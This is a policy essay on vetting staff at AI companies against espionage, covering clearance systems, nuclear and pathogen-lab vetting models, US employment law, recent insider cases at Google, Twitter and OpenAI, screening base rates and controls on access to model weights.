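The second guideline, *Foreign Influence*, concerns connections that could expose someone to pressure or give them a reason to help another country. Examples include a relative abroad, a flatmate with risky ties, or a large investment in a foreign business. According to *Personnel Vetting 101 Applicant Toolkit* (Walsh, Beaghley and colleagues, 2026), no country is blacklisted and dual citizenship does not disqualify anyone. Adjudicators look at the particular relationship and what the foreign government could do with it.

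Vetting officers worry that an applicant in financial trouble may be easier to bribe or coerce. A mortgage or student loan paid on time is not usually a problem, and neither is a single overdue bill. Gambling debts that the applicant has ignored are much worse than medical debts they are paying off.

If the government intends to turn down a contractor's employee, it sends a statement of reasons. The employee can answer in writing or ask for a hearing before an administrative judge. In one foreign-influence case, the Department of Defense (2017) granted access to sensitive information to an applicant with ties to Afghanistan who had asked for a hearing. In another, the Department of Defense (2018) refused a clearance to an applicant who had chosen a decision on the written record. Two cases can't show that a hearing helps, but a hearing does let the judge question the applicant.

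Appeals can also be slow. Judge Coacher (2022) refused a clearance over foreign influence 19 months after the government sent its reasons. The losing side can go to an appeal board, but the Supreme Court held in 1988 that nobody has a right to a clearance, and courts don't normally reconsider an agency's judgement about who is a security risk.

The government used to reinvestigate people with clearances every five to ten years. Continuous vetting now checks them regularly for signs of terrorism, foreign travel, suspicious payments, crime and bad debts, among other things. Clearance holders must also report certain changes and risky behaviour themselves, and update the questionnaire every five years. Such a system will produce many alerts. Jamison (2026), in *Contractors Seek DCSA Metrics on Continuous Vetting*, reports that after complaints from contractors, DCSA was gathering information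 on how it resolves them.

### Why most AI staff fall outside the system

Most employees of a private AI company can't get a clearance because their jobs don't involve classified information. Under the executive order on classification, information can be classified only if the government owns it, controls it or had it produced. A version of Claude trained on classified documents might meet that test, but Claude's ordinary weights don't, however valuable they are to a foreign spy.

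In 2020, DCSA began requiring contractors to give a government contract number when they request a background investigation. Anthropic's Top Secret facility clearance lets it sponsor employees who do classified work for the Pentagon, but it couldn't sponsor a researcher who only trains commercial models.

Citizenship is the other obstacle. Only US citizens can get a clearance, though others are in rare cases given limited access. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology estimated that about 70% of leading AI researchers in the United States in 2023 were born or educated abroad. Many of them have presumably become citizens, and others were Americans who studied abroad, so the ineligible share must be well below 70%. It is probably still large enough that a company could not simply require clearances for its best research jobs.

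The lack of clearances makes it harder for the government and the companies to help each other. LawAI's *Building AI surge capacity* (2025) found that most American experts in AI security work outside government, and that existing hiring and clearance procedures were too slow to bring them in during a crisis. According to *AI Security Priorities* (2026), companies without suitable vetting also can't receive classified intelligence about threats against them.

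*AI Security Priorities* describes two solutions. The government could extend clearances to AI researchers in sensitive roles, or it could run parts of the investigation, such as a check for links to foreign intelligence services, without issuing a clearance. The second looks more practical because it would not require officials to treat commercial weights as state secrets or exclude all non-citizens.

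### British vetting levels

Britain grades its checks in a similar way. Employers carry out the lowest level themselves, and a government body, UK Security Vetting, handles the other three.

| Level | Typical purpose | Main checks | Usual UK residence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline standard | Government staff and contractors | Identity, right to work, recent jobs, unspent convictions | No fixed period |
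| Counter-Terrorist Check | Work near public figures or at sites terrorists might attack | The above, plus police and Security Service records | 3 years |
| Security Check | Regular access to Secret material | The above, plus credit records | 5 years |
| Developed Vetting | Regular access to Top Secret material | The above, plus a full review of finances and interviews with the applicant and referees | 10 years |

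A Security Check corresponds roughly to an American Secret clearance, and Developed Vetting to Top Secret. British rules put more weight on residence than on nationality, although some government posts are only for British citizens. An Indian engineer could therefore pass a Security Check after six years in London, but could not normally get a Secret clearance after six years in San Francisco. As in the United States, a sponsor must show that the job needs the clearance.

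### Nuclear plants and dangerous pathogens

Congress and its regulators have already extended vetting to private employees who handle no government secrets. At a commercial nuclear plant, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission requires the operator to vet anyone who will enter protected areas without an escort, including contractors. (The Energy Department has a separate system for its own nuclear work, and the Department of Energy applies the SEAD 4 guidelines there.)

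The plant operator checks the applicant's identity, recent employment, credit history and references. It sends fingerprints to the FBI through the commission and arranges a psychological assessment and drug and alcohol tests. An official at the operator, rather than the commission, then decides whether to approve the applicant. Anyone the operator refuses can find out why and ask for an independent internal review.

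After that, supervisors and colleagues must report worrying behaviour. The operator randomly tests at least half the workforce for drugs and alcohol each year, and repeats the criminal and credit checks at least every five years. Operators also share records, so someone who has lost access at one plant can't start at another without the new operator knowing. The commission inspects the operator's programme and can penalise failures.

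The US government decides who may have access to dangerous pathogens. Under a 2002 law, a laboratory that works with agents such as anthrax or Ebola must register and name everyone who needs access. Each person sends a form and fingerprints to the FBI, which checks its databases for legal bars such as a serious criminal conviction, illegal drug use or certain kinds of psychiatric commitment. The law also bars foreigners from countries that the State Department lists as sponsors of terrorism, unless they are US permanent residents.

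The FBI can also report a reasonable suspicion that someone works for a foreign power. The Health or Agriculture Department then grants access for up to three years or refuses it. For the most dangerous agents, the laboratory must also assess each person's suitability and keep watching for problems.

A nuclear-style law for AI could define a protected zone as any system on which a person could copy unencrypted weights. The company would have to vet everyone with unsupervised access to that zone. An agency would set the vetting rules and could inspect the company's records. People who hadn't passed could still use the model through an API, much as a visitor can walk round a nuclear plant with an escort. If Anthropic dismissed someone for copying files, a shared register would also stop that person from getting the same access at OpenAI.

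Under a pathogen-style law, the company would send the FBI a list of names. The FBI would compare them with its intelligence files, which no private employer can access, and an agency would tell the company only whether each person was approved or refused. This would work better against a known foreign agent, and the government would not have to reveal its sources. But the check is mostly a search of existing records, so it would reveal little about a person who had none.

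The best vetting scheme would probably combine an initial government check with ongoing monitoring by the company. It would have to cover cloud providers too, because a technician at Amazon or Google might be able to reach Anthropic's weights even if Anthropic had carefully controlled its own staff's access. It should also include a count of the people with access. Having fewer of them makes vetting cheaper and leaves a foreign intelligence service fewer people to approach, and RAND's 2024 report on securing weights made reducing that number a priority.

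Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* proposes a national programme to protect AI systems from the most capable states, and includes personnel security in it. Feldman, Xiao and Dagher (2026) likewise argue in *Eight Ways the President Can Secure U.S. AI Companies* that the government should treat the security of AI companies as its own responsibility rather than a private business decision.

The Trump administration has so far offered help with vetting without requiring it. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), issued in June, gave defence, energy and intelligence officials 120 days to develop partnerships with "willing" companies, which could include "assisting with personnel vetting". Crowell & Moring's *National security memorandum aims to accelerate deployment of AI and streamline procurement*, a law firm's summary, stresses that the partnerships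 are voluntary. The memorandum doesn't specify which records officials would search or what they would tell the company.

### What AI companies do now

AI companies promised the Biden White House some of these protections in 2023. They voluntarily committed to detect insider threats and to limit access to model weights to people whose jobs required it. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) later assessed the companies on these commitments, counting a restriction only if it applied to the weights themselves, since a company can guard its code closely and still let too many people copy a model.

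The companies have also been hiring people who used to catch spies. Figures from Revelio Labs, a workforce data firm, which Ma (2026), in *The hottest job in AI right now may be counterintelligence*, takes from Reuters, show the number hired for counterintelligence work:

| | 2024 | 2025 | 2026, to mid-November |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 9 | 14 | 33 |
| OpenAI | Not reported | 9 | 22 |

Most of these jobs pay between $200,000 and $500,000 a year. If all 56 of Anthropic's recruits had stayed, the company would have had one for about every 85 employees in June 2026. That is a lot for a private company, although the figures don't show how many investigate colleagues and how many study outside threats.

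OpenAI has hired from the CIA and separates parts of its offices with "tented spaces" and turnstiles, according to a Financial Times report summarised in *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026). Anthropic has recruited former intelligence staff to monitor "internal risk". Meta's Superintelligence Lab has a building that other employees can't enter, and even senior vice-presidents need approval to visit.

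Vetting starts before anyone is hired. Anthropic told investors that people seeking jobs under false identities had targeted it and that it expected more. It also warned that states and competitors could pressure employees after they joined, which a check at hiring can't detect. The company says it has strict personnel vetting, access controls and insider-risk monitoring, but outsiders can't tell how strict they are. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (2026) suggests that developers report a summary of their checks for high-risk roles and any violations of security rules. A regulator could compare these reports without learning anything private about an individual.

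AI agents are a gap in personnel vetting, because they may have access to the same systems as employees but checks on finances and relatives don't apply to them. Martin and Mercer (2025), in *I'm Sorry Dave*, say that specialists in AI and in personnel security have hardly worked together, and argue that methods for managing human insiders could help with AI insiders. Employers can limit access and log activity for agents as well as for people.

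### Khawam and Schnabel's proposal

Khawam and Schnabel's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent*, published in Just Security, contains the most detailed plan for AI companies. They wrote it after the June export order cut off Anthropic's foreign staff from two models. Citing The Information, they add that officials had earlier considered barring foreign employees at American AI companies from frontier models altogether, until the industry objected.

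They would have each company adopt a technology control plan, a written set of rules on who may reach sensitive technology and under what conditions. Defence contractors and chipmakers have used such plans for decades. The amount of vetting would depend on what harm a person could do with their access:

- Most employees would need only a check of their immigration status and of government lists of restricted people.
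- People who query unreleased models, or test them for hacking or weapons skills, would go through a deeper review of their foreign contacts.
- The few who could move raw weights or disable safeguards would complete a detailed questionnaire and go through continuous vetting, with standards adapted from SEAD 4.

The review of foreign contacts comes from the US arms export rules, which ask about "substantive contacts" such as regular travel to certain countries, business ties there or continuing contact with their agents. Nationality alone doesn't decide the matter. (The State Department wrote that rule for foreign companies that receive American defence technology, so an American AI company could copy its questions but not rely on it as legal permission.)

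Khawam and Schnabel also want companies to log employees' prompts to internal models and the models' outputs. In most industries it is enough to record who opened which file, but an AI model could produce controlled weapons information that was never in a file.

Vetting would not remove the need for export licences. Some exceptions let companies share controlled technology with citizens of partner countries, but no comparable exception covers Chinese citizens. Each licence application covers one person. The government's policy is to refuse licences for sharing technical data on weapons with Chinese citizens. Khawam and Schnabel would therefore keep some employees away from particular tests, such as those meant to draw out weapons information, while letting them do other work.

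Some politicians want to exclude people by citizenship rather than examine their contacts. In January 2026, eleven senators asked the energy secretary to ban Chinese citizens from America's national laboratories. According to New Kerala's *US Senators Demand Ban on Chinese Citizens at National Labs* (2026), they argued that vetting is insufficient because Chinese law obliges citizens to help the intelligence services. The Senate Energy and Natural Resources Committee has also held a hearing on the risk from foreign researchers at those laboratories.

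The senators have a point, because an honest researcher with no suspicious contacts could still face threats against parents in China. But permanent residents and naturalised Americans may also have parents there, and a ban based on citizenship would not cover the naturalised Americans. It would also deprive American companies of skilled researchers. Khawam and Schnabel cite a finding that 38% of the researchers who published at leading AI conferences had taken their first degree in China. If American companies turned such people away, many would work for Chinese developers instead.

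Vetting staff by their access therefore seems better than vetting them by citizenship, but companies should apply it to everyone. Khawam and Schnabel write mainly about foreign employees. A company that gave the long questionnaire only to its foreign staff would miss Americans whom a foreign intelligence service had recruited, and would give the foreign staff a good reason to sue.

### What employment law allows

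**Citizenship and national origin.** The Immigration and Nationality Act prohibits most employers from rejecting people because of their citizenship status. It protects citizens, refugees, people with asylum and most permanent residents, but not people on temporary work visas. A permanent resident can lose the protection by waiting more than six months to apply for citizenship after becoming eligible.

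The Civil Rights Act of 1964 prohibits national-origin discrimination, including against visa holders. The Supreme Court held in 1973 that requiring citizenship is not in itself national-origin discrimination, but an employer can't use such a requirement as a pretext for excluding people from a particular country, such as China. An older civil rights law gives everyone an equal right to make contracts, and several federal courts have applied it to discrimination against non-citizens. California also restricts discrimination based on immigration status.

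Both of the main federal laws have security exceptions, but an AI company can't use them just by deciding that a job is sensitive or by adopting its own vetting policy. The Civil Rights Act lets an employer reject someone who has not met a security requirement imposed under a federal statute or executive order. The immigration law allows discrimination by citizenship status if a law, regulation, executive order or government contract requires it.

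Export controls don't normally justify hiring only citizens either, because permanent residents, refugees and people with asylum may receive controlled technology without a licence. In 2023 General Motors paid $365,000 to settle Justice Department claims over export checks that included making newly hired permanent residents show a foreign passport.

A company may ask every job applicant about contacts with foreign governments, but a rule that rejected far more people of one national origin could be unlawful unless the company showed that the job required it. Donald Trump told federal agencies in April 2025 to give such cases low priority, but employees can still sue.

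**Lie detectors.** Since 1988, federal law has prohibited most private employers from requiring or suggesting a polygraph test. One exception lets a company ask an employee to take a test during an investigation of a specific theft or similar loss. The employee must have had access to the stolen property, and the company must reasonably suspect them and explain why in writing. If model weights were stolen, a company could therefore ask an engineer who met these conditions to take a test, but it could not test all its engineers every year as a precaution. The government can test employees of some defence and intelligence contractors for counterintelligence purposes, but not the staff of an ordinary AI company.

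**Credit and criminal records.** An employer that buys a credit report or background check from an outside firm needs the applicant's written consent. Before rejecting someone because of the report, the employer must give them a copy. California prohibits credit checks for most jobs, but its exception for work with trade secrets would almost certainly cover access to model weights.

California employers must also make a conditional job offer before they ask about criminal convictions. They must then consider how the offence relates to the job and let the applicant respond. A conviction for stealing a former employer's files would be a strong reason to withdraw the offer, while an old conviction for drunk driving would be a weak one.

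Another California law, the Investigative Consumer Reporting Agencies Act, is a particular problem for counterintelligence. If an outside firm investigates an applicant's character or way of life, the employer must disclose the nature of the inquiry and let the applicant request the report. Tom Lyons of the 2430 Group, which works against economic espionage, told a Senate committee that a counterintelligence assessment "is not something that should be shared with the employment candidate". He is right that sharing it could show a spy what the company knows, but applicants also need to see the report to correct any errors in it.

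A company can avoid part of the problem by using its own investigators, which may be one reason to employ so many former intelligence officers. It would still have to give the applicant copies of any public records it used, unless the applicant had waived that right. Khawam and Schnabel propose that the government keep the sensitive information and give the company only a recommendation. They also suggest that Congress override the state's disclosure rules for a narrow set of AI jobs. If Congress does, it should also let applicants challenge a refusal before someone who has seen the evidence, as contractors can when the Pentagon refuses them a clearance.

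### Two applicants for the same job

Suppose two engineers apply to an AI company in San Francisco for a job that involves copying weights between data centres. Both are Chinese citizens and equally qualified. Lin has been a permanent resident for two years, while Wei has an H-1B, a temporary visa for skilled workers.

| The company wants to | Lin, permanent resident | Wei, visa holder |
|---|---|---|
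| Ask about the right to work and need for sponsorship | Yes | Yes |
| Ask for the country of citizenship to check export rules | Not needed once permanent residence is clear | Yes |
| Reject the applicant for not being a citizen | No | Risky, because other laws may forbid it |
| Reject the applicant for being Chinese | No | No |
| Ask about ties to foreign governments | Yes, if it asks everyone applying for the job | Yes, on the same condition |
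| Check credit and, after an offer, convictions | Yes | Yes |
| Require a polygraph test | No | No |

The company can share its technology with Lin as freely as with an American, but it must check whether Wei's job involves anything that needs a licence for China. Access to weights would not normally need one, since weights are no longer on the export control list, but access to some chip designs or weapons information might. To employ Wei, the company would also have to file a visa petition stating whether it needed such a licence.

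If the questionnaire revealed that Lin's brother worked for a Chinese intelligence service, the company could consider that tie. Its decision would be easier to defend if it would also have rejected an American with a similar family tie, and if it offered Lin a job without access to model weights. It couldn't assume that Wei had such a tie just because Wei was born in Beijing.

If Congress made vetting compulsory, the result would depend on which system it copied:

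| Model for the law | Lin | Wei |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear plants | Could get access after the company's checks | Could get access after the company's checks |
| Pathogen laboratories, with the existing country rule | Could get access after the FBI's check | Could get access after the FBI's check, since China is not on the terrorism list |
| Pathogen laboratories, with China added to the list | Could still get access, as a permanent resident | Barred |
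| Security clearances | Barred, as a non-citizen | Barred, as a non-citizen |

In each case, the company could lawfully refuse access to someone who had failed a federal requirement, because the security exceptions would now apply. It still couldn't add its own ban on Chinese applicants who had met the requirement. The polygraph ban would also remain unless Congress changed it, and state background-check rules would still apply unless they conflicted with the new law or Congress had overridden them.

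## How much espionage vetting can prevent

Checks at hiring can only find warning signs that already exist. In the three best-known recent cases at American technology companies, the employees began the conduct that led to charges at least a year after starting work. Later checks have a better chance of catching a spy, but they also put many innocent people under suspicion.

### Linwei Ding at Google

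Google hired Linwei Ding, a Chinese software engineer, in 2019 to work on the software that runs its AI data centres. He began copying confidential files in May 2022, according to the original indictment, the U.S. Department of Justice's *United States of America v. Linwei Ding* (2024). It says he pasted text into the Notes program on his work laptop, converted the notes to PDFs and uploaded them to a personal account, which helped him evade Google's monitoring. The government counted 1,255 documents, or about 14,000 pages, according to Courthouse News' *Former Google engineer convicted of stealing AI trade secrets for Chinese companies*. The trade secrets in those documents concerned chips and the software that links thousands of chips together, not model weights.

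In June 2022 a Chinese start-up offered Ding the job of chief technology officer. He later founded his own company in Shanghai, and he did not tell Google about the offer or the company.

Google noticed another upload in December 2023 and questioned Ding on 8 December. He said he had wanted a record of his work, and signed a statement that he had deleted everything. That same day a colleague scanned Ding's badge at a Google building to make it look as if he was there, although he was in China (Law360's *Ex-Google Software Engineer Stole AI Secrets, Feds Say*). Google searched his network history and found the earlier uploads only after learning on 29 December that he had appeared at a Beijing investor conference as a chief executive. By then he had downloaded the stolen files to his own computer. The FBI carried out its first search on 6 January, the day before his one-way flight to Beijing.

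A jury convicted Ding in January 2026 of seven counts of stealing trade secrets and seven of economic espionage. In August, Judge Vince Chhabria threw out the espionage counts because prosecutors had not shown that Ding intended to benefit China's government or knew that he would, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026). Ding received a sentence of one day less than a year and had to pay nearly $190,000 in restitution, Miller (2026) reports. He is appealing.

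A check on Ding in 2019 would have found a Chinese citizen with no known tie to a Chinese AI company. Google's best chance to catch him came on 8 December 2023, when a search of older logs would have shown that the statement he signed was false. Judge Chhabria called the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble", as quoted in Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*. It still went unnoticed for a year and a half, so a trained spy could probably have done much better.

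### Saudi agents at Twitter

The Twitter case involved information about people rather than technology. According to the federal complaint of November 2019, a Saudi official cultivated two employees whom Twitter had hired in 2013. One of them, Ahmad Abouammo, was an American citizen who managed relations with prominent users in the Middle East. In December 2014 he met the official in London and received a luxury watch. He then looked up private details of an account that criticised the Saudi government, and payments of about $300,000 followed.

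Ali Alzabarah, a Saudi engineer who helped keep the site running, met the same official in Washington in May 2015. Within about a week he began looking up users' private data, and by November he had opened the records of more than 6,000 accounts. Twitter confronted him on 2 December and sent him home. He flew to Saudi Arabia the next day. The New York Times later reported that Western intelligence officials had warned the company about him. A jury convicted Abouammo in 2022 of acting as an unregistered foreign agent.

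Hiring checks would almost certainly have failed here too, since the official approached both men more than a year after they joined. A simple limit on access to the data would have worked much better, because neither man needed it for his job.

### The recording device at OpenAI

Abdulrahman Alfozan, a Saudi engineer, joined OpenAI in July 2025. On 30 September 2026, staff found an audio recorder, wrapped in toilet paper, plugged into the back of a television in an executive conference room. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026), cameras had filmed Alfozan on several dates near the room, which he had no authority to enter. Prosecutors say that on 5 October he went in and looked behind the television. They also say security staff opened a bag he had left elsewhere and found a similar recorder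 with his wallet and ID (Bot Mutiny, *OpenAI Employee Charged Over Hidden Recording Device*, 2026).

OpenAI fired Alfozan, and the FBI arrested him on 9 October. The company told the Associated Press that it had used its own models to work out where the device came from and had no sign that he had improperly accessed weights, source code or customer data (Tucker (2026), in *FBI arrests OpenAI employee accused of placing recording device*).

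Alfozan pleaded not guilty in November to one charge of intercepting conversations, which carries up to five years in prison. His trial is due to begin in January 2027. Prosecutors have not charged him with stealing trade secrets or acting for Saudi Arabia. His lawyer wrote that prosecutors had admitted finding "no new evidence" for either theory. Prosecutors replied that their investigation was not over (Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bugging Case* (2026)).

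Alfozan's case is the only one of the three in which a hiring check might have found something relevant. Prosecutors allege that he was often in touch with a member of the Saudi royal family throughout 2025 and 2026, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Engineer Ordered Held Pending Trial* (2026). If so, the contact may have begun before OpenAI hired him, and a question about foreign officials could have revealed it, though he could have left it out of his answer. The royal was also allegedly recruiting him for an AI project in Saudi Arabia, and many honest engineers get job offers from abroad.

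His alleged searches at work would have been a better warning. Prosecutors say he asked an internal AI tool which OpenAI officials were likely to meet Saudi ministers, and repeatedly asked about meeting rooms and calendars. An engineer might have an innocent reason for any one of these questions, but together they would have justified talking to him before 28 September, when OpenAI believes the device was installed.

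Five people told Reuters that staff had complained about OpenAI's security since before it launched ChatGPT in 2022 (*OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years, sources say*, carried by AsiaOne, 2026). They said that most of the company's code sat in one repository, so anyone with access could see details of projects they didn't work on. The repository's size may once have deterred thieves, but an AI agent can now search it quickly. Some staff concluded that managers cared more about keeping up with Google and Anthropic than about security.

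OpenAI replied that it invests heavily in security and keeps its most sensitive work, including model weights, in separate systems with strict controls. One source said that the company moved a quarter of its production engineers to security work in August 2026. That was before anyone found the recorder, so OpenAI can fairly say it had already begun to respond, though its critics say it was several years late.

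| | Started work | Conduct began | Company acted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ding, Google | May 2019 | May 2022 | December 2023 |
| Abouammo, Twitter | November 2013 | December 2014 | Not before he left in May 2015 |
| Alzabarah, Twitter | August 2013 | May 2015 | December 2015 |
| Alfozan, OpenAI (alleged) | July 2025 | September 2026 | October 2026 |

### When people turn to spying

PERSEREC, a Defense Department research centre, found the same pattern in a much larger set of cases. Its studies cover espionage by Americans from 1947 onwards, and Katherine Herbig's 2017 report for the centre covers 209 people. The centre's researchers found that most spies had not taken their jobs in order to spy but turned to it later. A majority volunteered without being approached by a foreign agent. Some had recently gone through a crisis such as a divorce or a death in the family.

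Aldrich Ames, for example, joined the CIA in 1962 and began selling secrets to the Soviet Union in 1985, when he was short of money. One exception is Ana Montes, who had already agreed to help Cuba when she joined the Defense Intelligence Agency in 1985 and spied there for 16 years.

These studies include only spies whom the authorities caught and publicly identified. Agents whom a foreign service trained and planted may be harder to catch, so their true share of all spies could be higher. Most of the people in the studies worked for the government or the military, where pay and temptations differ from those at an AI company.

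Even so, the findings are a strong argument for checking people again after they start, and how soon those checks happen matters a lot. If Google had repeated its checks every five years, as the government used to do for many clearances, Ding's first repeat check would have been due in May 2024, four months after he left. Both Twitter employees also left within five years of starting.

Continuous checks of public records might have turned up Ding's Shanghai company, but they would have been less useful at Twitter. Some of Abouammo's money went to a relative's bank account in Lebanon, where an American credit check wouldn't find it. Alzabarah began accessing users' accounts so soon after his meeting in Washington that outside records were unlikely to expose him in time. Twitter's own logs could have, because they recorded every account he accessed.

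### Ten spies among 10,000 employees

Spies are rare, and this makes any screening test look worse in practice than its accuracy suggests. The US National Research Council, which advises the government on science, showed the problem in its 2003 report on lie detectors. It imagined 10,000 employees, ten of them spies, who all take a polygraph test. It assumed that the test was more accurate than the research on screening supported, and counted the results for a sensitive pass mark and a strict one:

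| | Sensitive: meant to catch most spies | Strict: meant to spare the innocent |
|---|---|---|
| Spies who fail | 8 | 2 |
| Innocent people who fail | 1,598 | 39 |
| Spies who pass | 2 | 8 |
| Innocent people who pass | 8,392 | 9,951 |

With the sensitive threshold, 1,606 people fail, but only eight of them are spies, about one in 200. With the strict threshold, 41 people fail and two are spies, but the other eight spies keep their jobs and can cite a passed test. Moving from strict to sensitive catches six more spies and puts 1,559 more innocent people under suspicion, about 260 for each extra spy. A different threshold would only trade one kind of error for the other. To reduce both, the employer needs a better test or more information.

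The council concluded that the polygraph was not accurate enough for screening employees. Defenders of the polygraph reply that it deters some spies and gets others to confess. The council accepted that this could happen, but pointed out that it doesn't show the test can detect lies. A passed test can also falsely reassure an employer. Ames passed two polygraph tests while he was working for Moscow.

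Ordinary AI companies can't screen staff with polygraphs, but the same arithmetic applies to questionnaires and monitoring software. If one in a thousand of Anthropic's roughly 4,747 employees were a spy, there would be about five spies. A screening tool as good as the hypothetical polygraph at its sensitive setting would catch about four of them and flag some 760 innocent colleagues. Nobody knows the real share of spies, but a lower one would mean more innocent people flagged for each spy caught.

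The same test is far more useful once there is a specific reason for suspicion. Suppose a company finds a recorder in a room that only 20 people have entered, and one of them must have planted it. Before any test, the chance that a given person did it is 5%. After a failed test at the sensitive setting, it is:

(0.05 × 0.8) ÷ (0.05 × 0.8 + 0.95 × 0.16) ≈ 21%

That is still far too low to dismiss someone, but it would help investigators decide whom to look at first.

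How a company handles the people who fail matters as much as the threshold. If a second check caught 80% of the spies among the council's 1,606 failures and wrongly flagged only 1% of the innocent, it would leave about 22 people, six of them spies, which is few enough for a company to investigate properly. This works only if the two checks make different mistakes. If both treat having parents in Beijing as a warning sign, the second will mostly repeat the errors of the first.

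### Controls that don't depend on judging people

A company can also make its models harder for anyone to steal, including spies it hasn't identified. RAND's 2024 report on protecting model weights sets out five security levels, each defined by the kind of attacker it would probably stop.

| Level | Attacker | Rough budget for one operation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | Up to $1,000 |
| 2 | Professionals looking for easy targets | Up to $10,000 |
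| 3 | Criminal groups and insiders | Up to $1 million |
| 4 | Leading states' standard operations | Up to $10 million |
| 5 | The most capable states' top-priority operations | Up to $1 billion |

Level 3 security is meant to stop insiders, but an employee who works for a foreign intelligence service has that service's money and tools, so stopping one may take level 4 or 5. In 2024, RAND's researchers thought no company could yet reach level 5 without government help. They recommended that developers keep model weights on a small number of closely monitored systems.

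Reducing the number of people with access helps more than any improvement in vetting is likely to. If one employee in a thousand were a spy and spies were spread at random, a company that let all 4,747 employees copy its weights would almost certainly have let in at least one. With 100 people the chance would be about 10%, and the imaginary polygraph would wrongly flag 16 of them, not 760. (The real improvement would be smaller, because a foreign service would concentrate on recruiting those 100.)

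Two-person approval forces a spy to recruit or fool a colleague before copying anything. If each person independently had a one in a thousand chance of being a spy, the chance that both were spies would be one in a million. A careless colleague is a more realistic danger than a second spy. Somebody at Google scanned Ding's badge for him because he asked, and a busy engineer might approve a friend's request for the same reason. The second person needs enough time and knowledge to refuse.

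Limits on outgoing data can slow the theft of a model because its weights are so large. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at two bytes each, fills two terabytes. A thief could copy it in about four and a half hours over a connection of one gigabit a second. If the company capped outgoing data at one megabyte a second, copying would take 23 days, which gives security staff time to notice. A thief who compressed the weights to a quarter of their size, with some loss of quality, would still need almost six days. Anthropic announced in May 2025 that it had introduced limits of this kind, along with two-person authorisation. But it excluded sophisticated insiders from the threats that its security standard had to protect against at the time.

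None of this would have helped much in the three cases above, because they involved so little data. Ding's 14,000 pages would probably fit in a few gigabytes, which someone could send out in about an hour even under that cap. A recording of a meeting is smaller still, and a spy can simply remember a research idea. Researchers quoted in *OpenAI bugging case highlights AI's insider threat problem* (DiMolfetta and Croxton, 2026) want tighter controls on staff access to sensitive information in general. That would help protect documents and code. But people who work on a new training method have to understand it, so to protect ideas a company depends more on vetting, monitoring and its employees' loyalty.

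A company should therefore spend most on controlling access to the weights, which only a few people need, and use vetting mainly to decide who those people are. To protect research secrets, it also needs to watch for unusual behaviour, such as a product engineer repeatedly asking about executives' meetings.

### The cost of losing foreign researchers

The strictest vetting would exclude foreigners, and some evidence suggests that this would remove spies. Alex Nowrasteh of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, identified 1,485 people involved in espionage and related crimes in the United States between 1990 and 2019. About 60% were born abroad, far more than immigrants' share of the population. PERSEREC found that American spies after 1990 were more likely than earlier ones to be naturalised citizens or to have foreign ties.

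But 39% of the people in Nowrasteh's count were born in the United States, and the total includes crimes such as illegal exports, which people with business abroad have more opportunity to commit. The immigrants in the count are also very few compared with the millions who did nothing wrong. Being foreign-born is therefore a very weak sign that a particular engineer is a spy.

The loss to research would be large, since many leading AI researchers took their first degree in China and most of those who come to the United States stay. The Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, reported in 2025 that of 100 leading Chinese AI researchers who worked at American institutions in 2019, 87 still did. The National Foundation for American Policy, which favours immigration, found in 2023 that 28 of 43 top American AI companies had at least one immigrant founder.

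Supporters of exclusion can answer that one stolen model might do more damage than the loss of many researchers. This is a serious argument for the few jobs that involve copying weights, because the company can usually find someone else to do them. It is much weaker for research jobs, because the skills are scarce and the company would certainly lose researchers but might not prevent a theft.

Suspicion can also drive people away even when nobody has excluded them. In 2018 the Justice Department began the China Initiative, a campaign against economic espionage in which it also prosecuted academics over undisclosed Chinese funding. MIT Technology Review found in 2021 that nearly 90% of the defendants it could identify were of Chinese heritage and that only about a quarter had been convicted, though some cases were still open. Agents arrested Gang Chen, an MIT mechanical engineer, in January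 2021, and prosecutors dropped all the charges a year later.

Yu Xie and colleagues surveyed about 1,300 scientists of Chinese descent at American universities, and reported in 2023 that 72% did not feel safe as researchers and 61% had thought about leaving the country. People who felt threatened may have been more likely to answer, and many who thought about leaving may not have left. The US Justice Department ended its China Initiative in 2022. Matthew Olsen, the department's head of national security, said he had found no sign of biased prosecutions but accepted that grouping the cases under that name had helped create a harmful perception of bias.

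A company can reduce this damage by telling people why they are suspected and letting them answer. It can also move someone to other work during an inquiry instead of dismissing them. These steps cost money and may warn a real spy, so a company will sometimes have to monitor someone before telling them why. A ban on foreigners in the most sensitive jobs would be simpler to run, but it would not have excluded Abouammo, an American citizen.

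## Relocation, copied models and foreign competitors

Researchers can leave a country whose rules they dislike, and in principle a whole company can follow them. A host country can also lose control of a model while the company stays, if someone publishes or steals the weights or a foreign developer builds something just as good.

### What a company would have to move

Registering Anthropic in another country would be the easiest step in relocating, since it is mostly paperwork, but the United States might still tax it as an American company. It would do so if the old shareholders kept at least 80% of the new foreign parent, unless at least a quarter of the group's staff, assets and income were in the new country. To meet the staff threshold, Anthropic would need nearly 1,200 people there, based on its size in June 2026.

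| Step | What the US could do | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Register abroad | Tax the company as American; block a foreign buyer | Neither gives it a say over the models |
| Move staff | Require licences for controlled technology they share abroad | Citizens are free to leave |
| Copy weights abroad | Require an export licence | Copies may already be abroad |
| Train abroad | Require licences to export advanced chips | Doesn't recover chips already abroad |

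The Commerce Department could send Anthropic a letter requiring a licence before it moves its weights abroad, and would have a stronger legal basis for this than it had for cutting off Fable 5's users in June. It would need a reason, such as the risk of a foreign military intelligence service getting the model, and that risk is harder to argue for France than for China. Amazon offers Claude models from European data centres, so some copies are presumably already abroad.

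The US government can sometimes regulate what Americans do abroad. In October 2022 it began requiring citizens and permanent residents to get a licence before helping certain Chinese factories make advanced chips. But that power is limited to weapons and military intelligence, so it probably wouldn't cover an American who trained a commercial model in Paris.

Computing would be the biggest obstacle to relocation, because Anthropic depends on American suppliers. If it moved its head office to Paris but kept training in Texas, the American government could still stop the training by acting against the data centre.

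### Manus moves to Singapore

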